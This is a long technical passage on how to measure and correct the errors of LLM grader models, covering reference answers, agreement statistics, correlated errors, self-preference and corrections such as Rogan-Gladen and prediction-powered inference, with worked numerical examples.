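How much a reference answer helps a grader depends on how many acceptable answers there are. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a grader on 500 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset of questions with true and invented answers. Without extra information, the grader had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.645. Background information on the question raised this to 0.852, the reference answer alone raised it to 0.919, and both together raised it to about 0.90. Part of the reference answer's advantage came from simple matching, because the correct answers in this dataset repeat the reference.

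When the researchers gave the grader a reference summary alongside the summary it had to check, it flagged more of the correct sentences as errors. In one comparison the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so it may have been partly noise. But it makes sense that a grader would flag a true sentence that the reference leaves out. The researchers concluded that a reference helps grading when it gives the only acceptable answer, but harms it when many answers are acceptable, as with summaries.

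Even for short factual questions, a correct reference can be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that relied on references judged 624 answers. They accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references didn't cover them. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. For 26 answers that the dataset labelled incorrect but the study's annotators judged correct, graders with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders that had retrieved facts on the question gave 0.65 to 0.78.

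Legal questions with an official answer produced a similar pattern. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader model given the official answer judged GPT-4o's replies to questions about statutes, as did two of the researchers. The grader agreed with the researchers in 88.3% of cases. Measured against their verdicts, it wrongly accepted 0.9% of all replies and wrongly rejected 10.8%. It accepted 85% of the correct replies and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72% by the researchers' count and 62.1% by the grader's. The grader's score was therefore too low, whereas scores tend to be too high when a grader has no reference answer.

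Some of the rejected replies were true but less specific than the official answer, and whether rejecting them is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants. *Beyond Case Law* would accept such a reply, but *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructed human graders to mark "December" as incorrect if the reference was "December 20". Evaluators have to decide whether less specific answers count as correct before they can measure a grader's errors.

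A grader can't rely on one official answer when it marks long legal arguments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how three models did on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected over 90%. Experienced members of the chamber and judges also assessed the models' work and were disappointed by how imprecise it was, even on formulaic questions of interpretation. Another language model's grading differed substantially from theirs.

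One exam is weak support for such a broad title. The disagreement alone also doesn't show that the grader model was wrong, since qualified lawyers can differ over how well someone has argued a case. But the examiners decide whether a candidate passes, so a grader model that can't predict their assessments can't replace them, even if its own assessments reflect the law more accurately.

### When the grader disagrees with the key

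We have assumed so far that a grader uses the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the reference conflicts with the answer the grader would have given itself. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer (a random swap), or Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper (a plausible swap). They then wrote one output that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and asked 13 grader models to grade both outputs against each reference. They counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference in the prompt.

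On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% of the time with randomly swapped ones. A grader that rejected every output would score 50% on the swapped version. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 36.2% on that version, so it must have accepted at least 27.6% of the outputs that contradicted the reference in its prompt. The most common failure was rejecting an output that plainly matched the false reference.

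Several results suggest that the graders were relying on the answers they would have given unaided. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the grader's own answer. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, on which a model's training is less reliable.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of grader models, but their results show that it affects some models much less than others. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on the same SciQ test and at most 2.8 on any dataset. A version of Qwen 3 30B trained to reason before it answers lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reliably have the same effect as such training. Its loss grew from 48.7 points to 66.2 on the random SciQ swaps, though it shrank on the plausible ones.

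Other graders follow a false reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests whether graders can tell if the values in tool calls, the instructions a model sends to another program, are right. When the researchers changed the reference to give a wrong value on two benchmarks, four graders accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer of the correct values and 20 to 58 points more of the wrong ones.

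These findings may be compatible. A value in a tool call, such as a user's travel date, depends on the conversation, so a grader can't have learned it in training, whereas it may well have learned the answer to a science question. If this explains the difference, a grader will follow a wrong answer key exactly when it has no other basis for judging the answer.

It isn't obvious that a grader should follow a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues count it as a fault when a grader departs from the reference, because its instructions are to grade against it. They also point out that some tests use false premises on purpose and that facts change after a model's training. If a country elects a new president, a grader that sticks to the old name is wrong. But they made their references false, so many of the verdicts they count as errors were factually correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders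 identify a reference as wrong, override it and grade the response correctly, and it seems strange to call this a failure of grading.

Whether letting a grader overrule the answer key helps on balance depends on which is wrong more often. Suppose a key has 30 false answers out of 1,000, and the grader would get 100 of the other questions wrong. If the grader always uses its own answers and is right about the 30, it corrects 30 false answers but replaces 100 correct ones with false ones. On a key as faulty as the original FrontierMath's, a strong grader might well do more good than harm. Its corrections would be less useful if it made the same mistakes as the model it was grading, a problem discussed in the section on agreement between graders.

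Even a grader that is usually right shouldn't silently overrule the answer key. Its score would then mix agreement with the key and the grader's own judgment of what is true, and nobody could tell which verdicts were based on which. It would be better for the grader to report whether the output matches the key and, separately, whether the key looks wrong. A person could then check the suspect answers and correct the key for every model being evaluated.

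### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, and often no reference covers everything in it. Some graders therefore split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each and report the share that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer states that organisers shortened the 1989 Cape Town race to 103 kilometres because of extreme heat. This contains three claims: the course was 103 kilometres long, the organisers had shortened it, and heat was the reason. If the grader finds a page that gives the length as 105 kilometres and contains nothing about shortening the course or the weather, it can mark the first claim as contradicted and the other two as unsupported.

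This method makes the grader depend less on its own knowledge. It also leaves a record, so a person who doubts a verdict can read the page the grader used. But the grader is now checking whether a source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If the page is wrong about the length, the grader will mark a false claim as supported. If no page mentions the heat, it will mark that claim as unsupported even though it may be true.

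Models that check citations also accept claims that the cited passage doesn't support, according to a finding cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). In the paper's own test, grader models judge whether a document is up to date by checking it against a deliberately incomplete record. The researchers score each grader's reason as well as its verdict, because a grader can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. Scoring the reasons would also help with claim-by-claim grading, where "unsupported" might mean that a source contradicts the claim, that the sources don't address it or that the search failed.

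Splitting an answer into claims also loses information. A grader might confirm that the day was hot and that the course was shorter than usual without checking whether one caused the other. A percentage of supported claims also weights every claim equally, so an answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95% whether the unsupported one is a trivial date or a fatal dose of medicine. An answer can even score 100% while leaving out what the user most needed to know.

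A grader that gives one overall mark can in principle take all this into account, but it has to set the weight of each fault itself. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compares overall marks with a more structured method. The study compared six pairs of rules for choosing among a model's answers, using eight groups of answers, to find which rule in each pair gives better results. One kind of grader marked each answer on a five-point scale. The other only picked a category of error, which a fixed table turned into a score. In 29 of the 48 comparisons with DeepSeek as the grader, and 21 with MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the systematic error in the five-point marks favoured the rule that people had found worse. With the error categories, this happened in only 4 comparisons for each model. The fixed table probably helps because the grader no longer sets the penalty for each answer,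 though somebody still has to choose the penalties.

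## What agreement between graders shows

An evaluator without a reliable answer key can still easily measure how often two graders agree. Researchers often defend a grader model by reporting how often its verdicts match people's. But two graders can agree most of the time even if both are bad at finding wrong outputs, because they may agree by chance or make the same mistakes.

### Agreement and chance

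Suppose two graders each accept 90% of outputs and give the same verdict on 85%. If each accepted 90% of outputs at random, they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

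In this case kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is this low because the graders mostly disagree about which outputs to reject. Out of 1,000 outputs, each grader rejects 100, but they agree on only 25 of those rejections.

A high kappa doesn't show that the graders are right. Two copies of a model that use the same faulty answer key can have a kappa of 1, because the formula compares their verdicts only with each other.

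Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 grader models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the models chose the same reply as people in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The percentages alone therefore make the graders look better than they are. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. The paper puts chance agreement at about a third, because a verdict can be the first reply, the second or a tie, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from grader models picking a winner where people saw none.

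Agreement with people's preferences was also a poor guide to whether a grader can recognise a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B matched people on 84% of the MT-Bench comparisons, almost as often as the best grader. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is labelled correct, it chose that answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its rank by kappa fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of JudgeBench's labels are wrong, but two other graders matched about 96% of all its labels, so the errors can't explain much of Llama's result.

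### Graders that agree with themselves

A grader can also be consistent without being right, so agreement between its runs doesn't show that its verdicts are correct. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the graders several times on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. But when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though each reply appeared equally often in both.

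*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a similar contrast for seven graders, which scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to real changes in the quality they were judging. Some reliability statistics depend mainly on the set of responses and very little on the grader. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a grader model gets a reliability of 0.52 on a statistic borrowed from exam research, and a grader that never made a mistake would get the same value.

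Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested what graders do when there is no difference to detect. They showed a grader two identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. In the main test, two Qwen models graded 102 such pairs under two different prompts, and neither ever preferred one copy to the other. (With 102 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

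A grader that always answered "tie" would also pass this test, so the researchers included pairs in which the benchmark labelled one answer as better. With an ordinary prompt, the two models chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. When the prompt told them to pick a winner only if it had a material advantage, the figures fell to 59% and 79%. The first model called 67 of its 204 comparisons a tie, up from 1 with the ordinary prompt.

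In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to prefer one of two identical answers 67% of the time. The expanded version traced all of these cases to pairs of empty or blank answers. On 40 pairs with actual text, the model always called a tie. It did much worse in a small exploratory test with answers that met the same requirements in different words. It chose a winner every time, and for 58 of 60 pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped. Three larger models did better on answers that the researchers could verify were equivalent. They compared 96 pairs of differently written programs that gave the same results on every permitted input, and called every pair a tie.

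### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Agreement is evidence of truth when graders would be unlikely to agree on a wrong verdict. Suppose three graders are each right on 80% of outputs and make mistakes independently, so that when one is wrong about an output, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. All three are right on 51.2% of outputs (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. When all three agree, their verdict is right 98.5% of the time.

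If the three share all their mistakes, they always agree, and the majority is right on 80% of outputs, exactly like each grader alone.

Real graders are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all three graders misjudge the same 10% of outputs, and each independently misjudges one in nine of the rest. Each grader is still right on 80% of outputs, but the majority is right on only 87%. Adding more graders of the same kind would never raise that above 90%, whereas a large enough group of fully independent graders would almost always be right.

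Voting also lowers accuracy if the graders are usually wrong. If three independent graders are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. This can happen on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

### How often language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

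Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key may also have raised the measured agreement, since every model that answers correctly when the key is wrong counts as having made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues' findings are still strong evidence against treating models as independent graders, because two models that make the same mistake will tend to accept it from each other, whatever its cause.

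They also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. A weaker model then gets credit for every mistake it shares with the grader, and a stronger one loses credit whenever it is right and the grader is wrong. As expected, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, and the researchers take this to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, since at least one of 15 models will often get a multiple-choice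 question right by luck. The comparison with the best model is also slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify that model.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction. The comparison with people is therefore meaningful only if the human figures come from questions that were about as hard to predict.

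### Graders that favour their own kind

A grader model may rate its own answers highly because it makes the same mistakes when grading, because it is biased toward their style, or because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from quality. One approach is to compare the model's rating of an answer with outside models' ratings of the same answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every grader ranked its own medical answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it doesn't depend on seeing the name. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found some self-preference in every model it tested, all of which handle images as well as text.

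The evidence that graders favour related models is more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as graders. After adjustment for each grader's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, graders were modestly less likely to call a response from their own model family unacceptable. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma model preferred its smaller relative's output 3.8 percentage points more often than the other graders did, and a Llama model preferred its smaller relative's output 2.6 points more often. A Qwen model preferred its smaller relative's output 2.8 points less often.

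Comparisons with outside graders can't show which grader is right. If only one model can solve a problem, it may rate its own correct answer much higher than the others do. That would look like self-preference, even though the others are wrong. Distinguishing self-preference from accurate grading requires questions with independently established answers.

Evaluators sometimes use a panel of models from different companies to reduce such biases. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared a panel of four models with two clinicians on 50 responses. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so a majority vote couldn't remove the leniency. Accepting a response only if all four models did, or leaving out the model from the same company as the one under test, seemed to work better. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the sample was small.

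### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate graders' accuracy from their verdicts alone. In the simplest case, two graders make independent mistakes, and each is right with the same probability p, whether the output is correct or wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If two graders mark outputs as pass or fail, and each is independently right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% therefore fits both p = 0.8 (0.64 + 0.04) and p = 0.2 (0.04 + 0.64). An evaluator can assume that the graders are right more than half the time, but the agreement rate doesn't support that assumption.

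If the two graders may differ in accuracy, there are many more possibilities. One might be perfect and the other right 68% of the time, or they might be right 90% and 72.5% of the time. A third grader settles this. For any two independent graders with accuracies a and b,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. It follows that B is right 80% of the time and C 70%. (The accuracies 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the evaluator still has to assume that the graders are better than chance.)

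Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, with doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It allows each grader to have a different sensitivity and specificity, and works roughly as follows:

1. Take the share of graders who accept an output as a first guess at the probability that it is correct.
2. Estimate each grader's sensitivity and specificity as if those probabilities were right.
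3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct, which gives more weight to graders who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Verdicts from only two graders don't contain enough information to estimate how accurate each grader is. The five unknowns are each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of outputs that are correct. Two graders can produce four combinations of verdicts, but the frequencies of those combinations must add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers. In 1980, S. L. Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if both are applied to two groups of people with different rates of disease. The second group adds three independent numbers and one unknown, its rate of disease, which makes six numbers for six unknowns.

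An evaluator could apply Hui and Walter's method to outputs from a strong and a weak model, but it requires each grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. That assumption would fail if the strong model's mistakes were more plausible and so harder to catch.

Both methods, in their standard form, also assume that the graders' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The three graders that all fail on the same 10% of outputs violate this assumption. Each pair of them agrees on 82% of outputs, so the calculation for three graders would put each one's accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 80%. Grading more outputs would make the evaluator more confident in the 90% figure without correcting it.

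With just three graders, an evaluator could not detect the problem from the verdicts, because independent graders who were each right 90% of the time would produce the same pattern. With more graders, an evaluator might notice more unanimous verdicts than expected, but these could come from easy questions as well as from shared mistakes. Statisticians have built models that allow for correlated errors, but these models require assumptions about the form of the correlation. Checking some unanimous verdicts by a better method would help far more (the section on trusted samples explains how to use such checks).

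### Human raters

People's mistakes can also correlate with a model's, particularly if they see its verdict first. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz warns against having people review a grader model's scores and correct the ones they disagree with. She cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. High agreement between such reviewers and the model is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

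Asking people to grade before they see the model's grade removes this influence, but Dietz points out that they still interpret instructions differently, overlook relevant information and change their criteria as they go. She prefers to have experts list the facts a good answer should contain and have a model search the outputs for them. She is developing tools of this kind, so she has a stake in the comparison.

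*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three grader models score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people. Each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The paper concludes that the models were consistent with one another but not with human judgement.

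This may be right, but an average of three people who hardly agree beyond chance is unreliable, so even an excellent grader couldn't match it closely. The low alpha also understates how closely the people agreed. Their scores on a five-point scale were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time. If most scores fall in a narrow range, chance agreement is high, and alpha can be low even when raters differ only slightly.

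Sometimes people disagree because the question allows more than one defensible rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and argue that the usual way of collecting human ratings conceals it. Suppose raters must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, and 40% answer yes. Each rater may think only one answer is reasonable. Or half of those who answered no may think yes would also have been reasonable, in which case 70% consider the comment at least arguably toxic. A website that removes comments that at least half of its raters consider arguably toxic should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second.

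Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people choose, yes and no answers can't distinguish between these cases, because infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same answers. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Another is to ask raters to select every answer they find reasonable, which the paper calls a response set.

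An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared ways of choosing a grader model for 11 rating tasks. When people and models had to give a single answer on toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people best, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. When agreement was measured using response sets, which include every answer a rater considers reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which outputs to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version covers nine models and reports losses of up to 31%.

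However, the researchers had to construct the human response sets in these comparisons, because the datasets contained only single answers. They assumed how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and varied that assumption over the range they had measured in the models. Their results therefore show how badly the usual method can go wrong if people behave as assumed, but not how often it does. Evaluators could find out with fairly little effort, since in the simulations, asking for both kinds of rating on just 100 items was enough to choose a grader almost as well as complete response sets would.

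Dawid and Skene's method also handles indeterminate questions badly, because it assumes that each item has exactly one true category. If most raters answer such a question the same way, the method counts the others as mistaken and gives their verdicts less weight on every other item, including those that do have a correct answer and that they judged correctly.

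## Estimating a grader's errors from a trusted sample

Comparing graders with one another can't reveal a mistake that they all make. To measure a grader's error rate, an evaluator needs some outputs that a more accurate but more expensive method has also graded. These outputs are called a trusted sample, and the better method's verdicts on them are called trusted labels. A few hundred trusted labels can correct a score based on many thousands of the grader's verdicts, although this saves less expert labour than one might hope.

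### Drawing the sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw outputs at random from those the grader will face, so that the sample has the same mix of models, questions and mistakes.
2. Have the better method grade them, for example an expert with access to sources. The expert must not see the grader's verdicts, because people who see a verdict first tend to accept it.
3. Run the grader on the same outputs, and calculate its sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with the trusted labels.
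4. Use these two rates to correct the score that the grader gave on the full set.
5. Report the corrected score with an interval that covers two sources of uncertainty: the full set is only a sample of what the model might produce, and the error rates come from a small number of trusted labels.

The random draw is easy to get wrong. An evaluator who checks only rejected outputs, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA, can't calculate either rate because they haven't counted the wrong outputs that the grader accepted.

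Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs is better, but it distorts the rates unless the evaluator weights the results. Take the weaker model from the earlier example, which is correct on 20% of its outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, the grader accepts 350, of which 160 are wrong, and rejects 650, of which 640 are wrong. An expert who checks 100 from each group will find about 46 wrong outputs that the grader accepted and 98 that it rejected. Without weighting, these counts give a specificity of 68%, but the true value is 80%. To correct this, the evaluator must count each accepted output in the sample 3.5 times and each rejected one 6.5 times.

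The resulting rates describe the grader's errors relative to the trusted labels. (The section on circularity asks what could make those labels trustworthy.)

### Correcting the score

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the earlier formula for the reported score. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate turns that formula into

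reported rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the weaker model, the reported rate is 35%, the sensitivity is 0.95, and the specificity is 0.80. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.75, which gives the correct true rate of 20%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is the difference between how often the grader accepts correct outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. If J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about correctness and no correction is possible. If J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

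Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected score. Leaving out some small adjustments, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the reported rate on n outputs, t is the corrected rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the trusted sample.

Suppose the grader has judged 1,000 outputs from the weaker model, and experts have checked another 200 of its outputs, which happen to be a perfectly typical sample. The grader accepts 38 of the 40 correct outputs in that sample and rejects 128 of the 160 wrong ones. The corrected score is then 20%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 28%. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity, so having it judge a million more outputs would narrow the interval only slightly.

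An interval that ignores the grader's errors would run from 32% to 38% and exclude the true value. In simulations with a different imperfect grader, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. Their own interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The evaluator could have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader. Experts found 40 of the 200 outputs in the trusted sample correct, which also gives 20%, but with a narrower interval, from 14.5% to 25.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the trusted sample only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of the sample that was correct.

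Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats trusted labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and grader verdicts are unlimited, both have to be above about 85%, and the true rate can't be too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven grader models they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. When they corrected win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes as the trusted sample, the intervals averaged between 18 and 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

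### Using error rates from other outputs

The correction is more practical if an evaluator can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works when the new outputs differ only in how many are correct. In the example, error rates measured on outputs from the stronger model, which is right 70% of the time, would correct the weaker model's score to exactly 20%, as long as the grader has the same error rates on both models' outputs.

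The grader's specificity on the trusted sample often differs from its specificity on the outputs being scored. Suppose the evaluator measured a specificity of 0.95 on outputs with obvious mistakes, but the grader catches only 80% of the weaker model's mistakes. The formula then gives a corrected score of (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 33%, which is barely closer to the true 20% than the uncorrected 35%.

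Correcting a model's score with grader error rates measured on another model can also make a wrong ranking worse. In the earlier example, the third model is correct on only 66% of its tasks, but its raw score was 2.1 points higher than that of the model that is correct on 70%, because the grader catches fewer of the third model's mistakes. If an evaluator corrects both scores with a specificity of 0.80, the better model gets 70% and the third model gets 72.8%. The correction divides the gap between the scores by 0.75, which widens it to 2.8 points.

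*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a much more extreme case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. When Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, so an evaluator would have been very confident of the wrong order. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

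The paper recommends reporting J for every model and being suspicious if it differs between them. This check would have worked in biology but not on the mathematics questions, where chance could explain the difference in J and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. Checking J also requires trusted labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from sharing them. Even an evaluator who grades only one model can't rely on a single measurement of the grader's error rates, because they may change when developers train the model against the grader (covered in the section on selection and training).

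### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who has trusted labels for the model in question can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the trusted sample to measure how far the grader's average is off:

estimate = average verdict on the large set + average of (trusted label − verdict) on the small set.

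Here 1 means correct or accepted, and 0 means wrong or rejected. For the weaker model, the average verdict on the large set is 0.35. In the trusted sample of 200 outputs, 40 are correct and the grader accepts 70, so the average gap is (40 − 70)/200, or −0.15. Adding this gap to 0.35 gives an estimate of 0.20, or 20% correct.

This method is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions. Both sets are random samples of the same model's outputs, so the grader's average verdict is the same in each, apart from chance. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, which leaves the average trusted label. The grader's errors therefore cancel, whatever their size or pattern.

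The argument fails if the trusted sample isn't drawn from the outputs being evaluated. On the stronger model, for example, the true rate is 70% and the reported rate is 72.5%, a gap of −2.5 points. Applying that gap to the weaker model's reported rate wrongly gives 32.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still work here, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both models.

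The prediction-powered estimate is most precise when the grader's verdicts nearly always match the trusted labels, because the gap is then nearly always 0 and a small sample measures it well. If they often differ, the gap is noisy, and adding it can make the estimate less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore takes a weighted average of these two estimates, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. In the example, the best weight on the prediction-powered estimate is 44%.

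| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 35% | 32.0% to 38.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 20% | 12.1% to 27.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 13.9% to 26.1% |
| 200 trusted labels alone | 20% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 20% | 15.5% to 24.5% |

The weighted version makes 200 trusted labels about as informative as 298. With unlimited verdicts, it would multiply the effective number of labels by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between verdicts and trusted labels. Here r² is about 0.40, so the factor is about 1.65, and 200 labels would be as informative as about 330 at most.

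An unbiased method can still give an estimate that is far off in any one sample. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, just outside that interval.

### The factor-of-two limit

The gain is smallest for new models that may be better than any available grader, which is where evaluators most want it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader can then at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 trusted labels without a grader needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the grader supplies.

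The first part of the proof shows that no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, so none can improve on the factor of 1 / (1 − r²). This assumes that labels and verdicts mark each output as either right or wrong, that the evaluator draws outputs at random, and that the method uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the questions. The second part shows that r² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is correct.

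A high rate of agreement with trusted labels doesn't show that a grader will reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model is correct on 90 of 100 outputs and the grader misjudges 10. The grader is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong outputs and makes its 10 errors by rejecting correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, r² is 0.44, and each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the grader. A grader that accepts everything also misjudges 10 outputs, but its verdicts don't help tell correct outputs from wrong ones, so each trusted label still counts as only one. Both graders agree with the trusted labels 90% of the time.

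High agreement with trusted labels does not show that a grader will rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues consider a grader that agrees with the trusted labels on a share r of every model's outputs, with nothing else known about its errors. They calculate that its raw scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. To guarantee the correct ranking of two models whose true scores are two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

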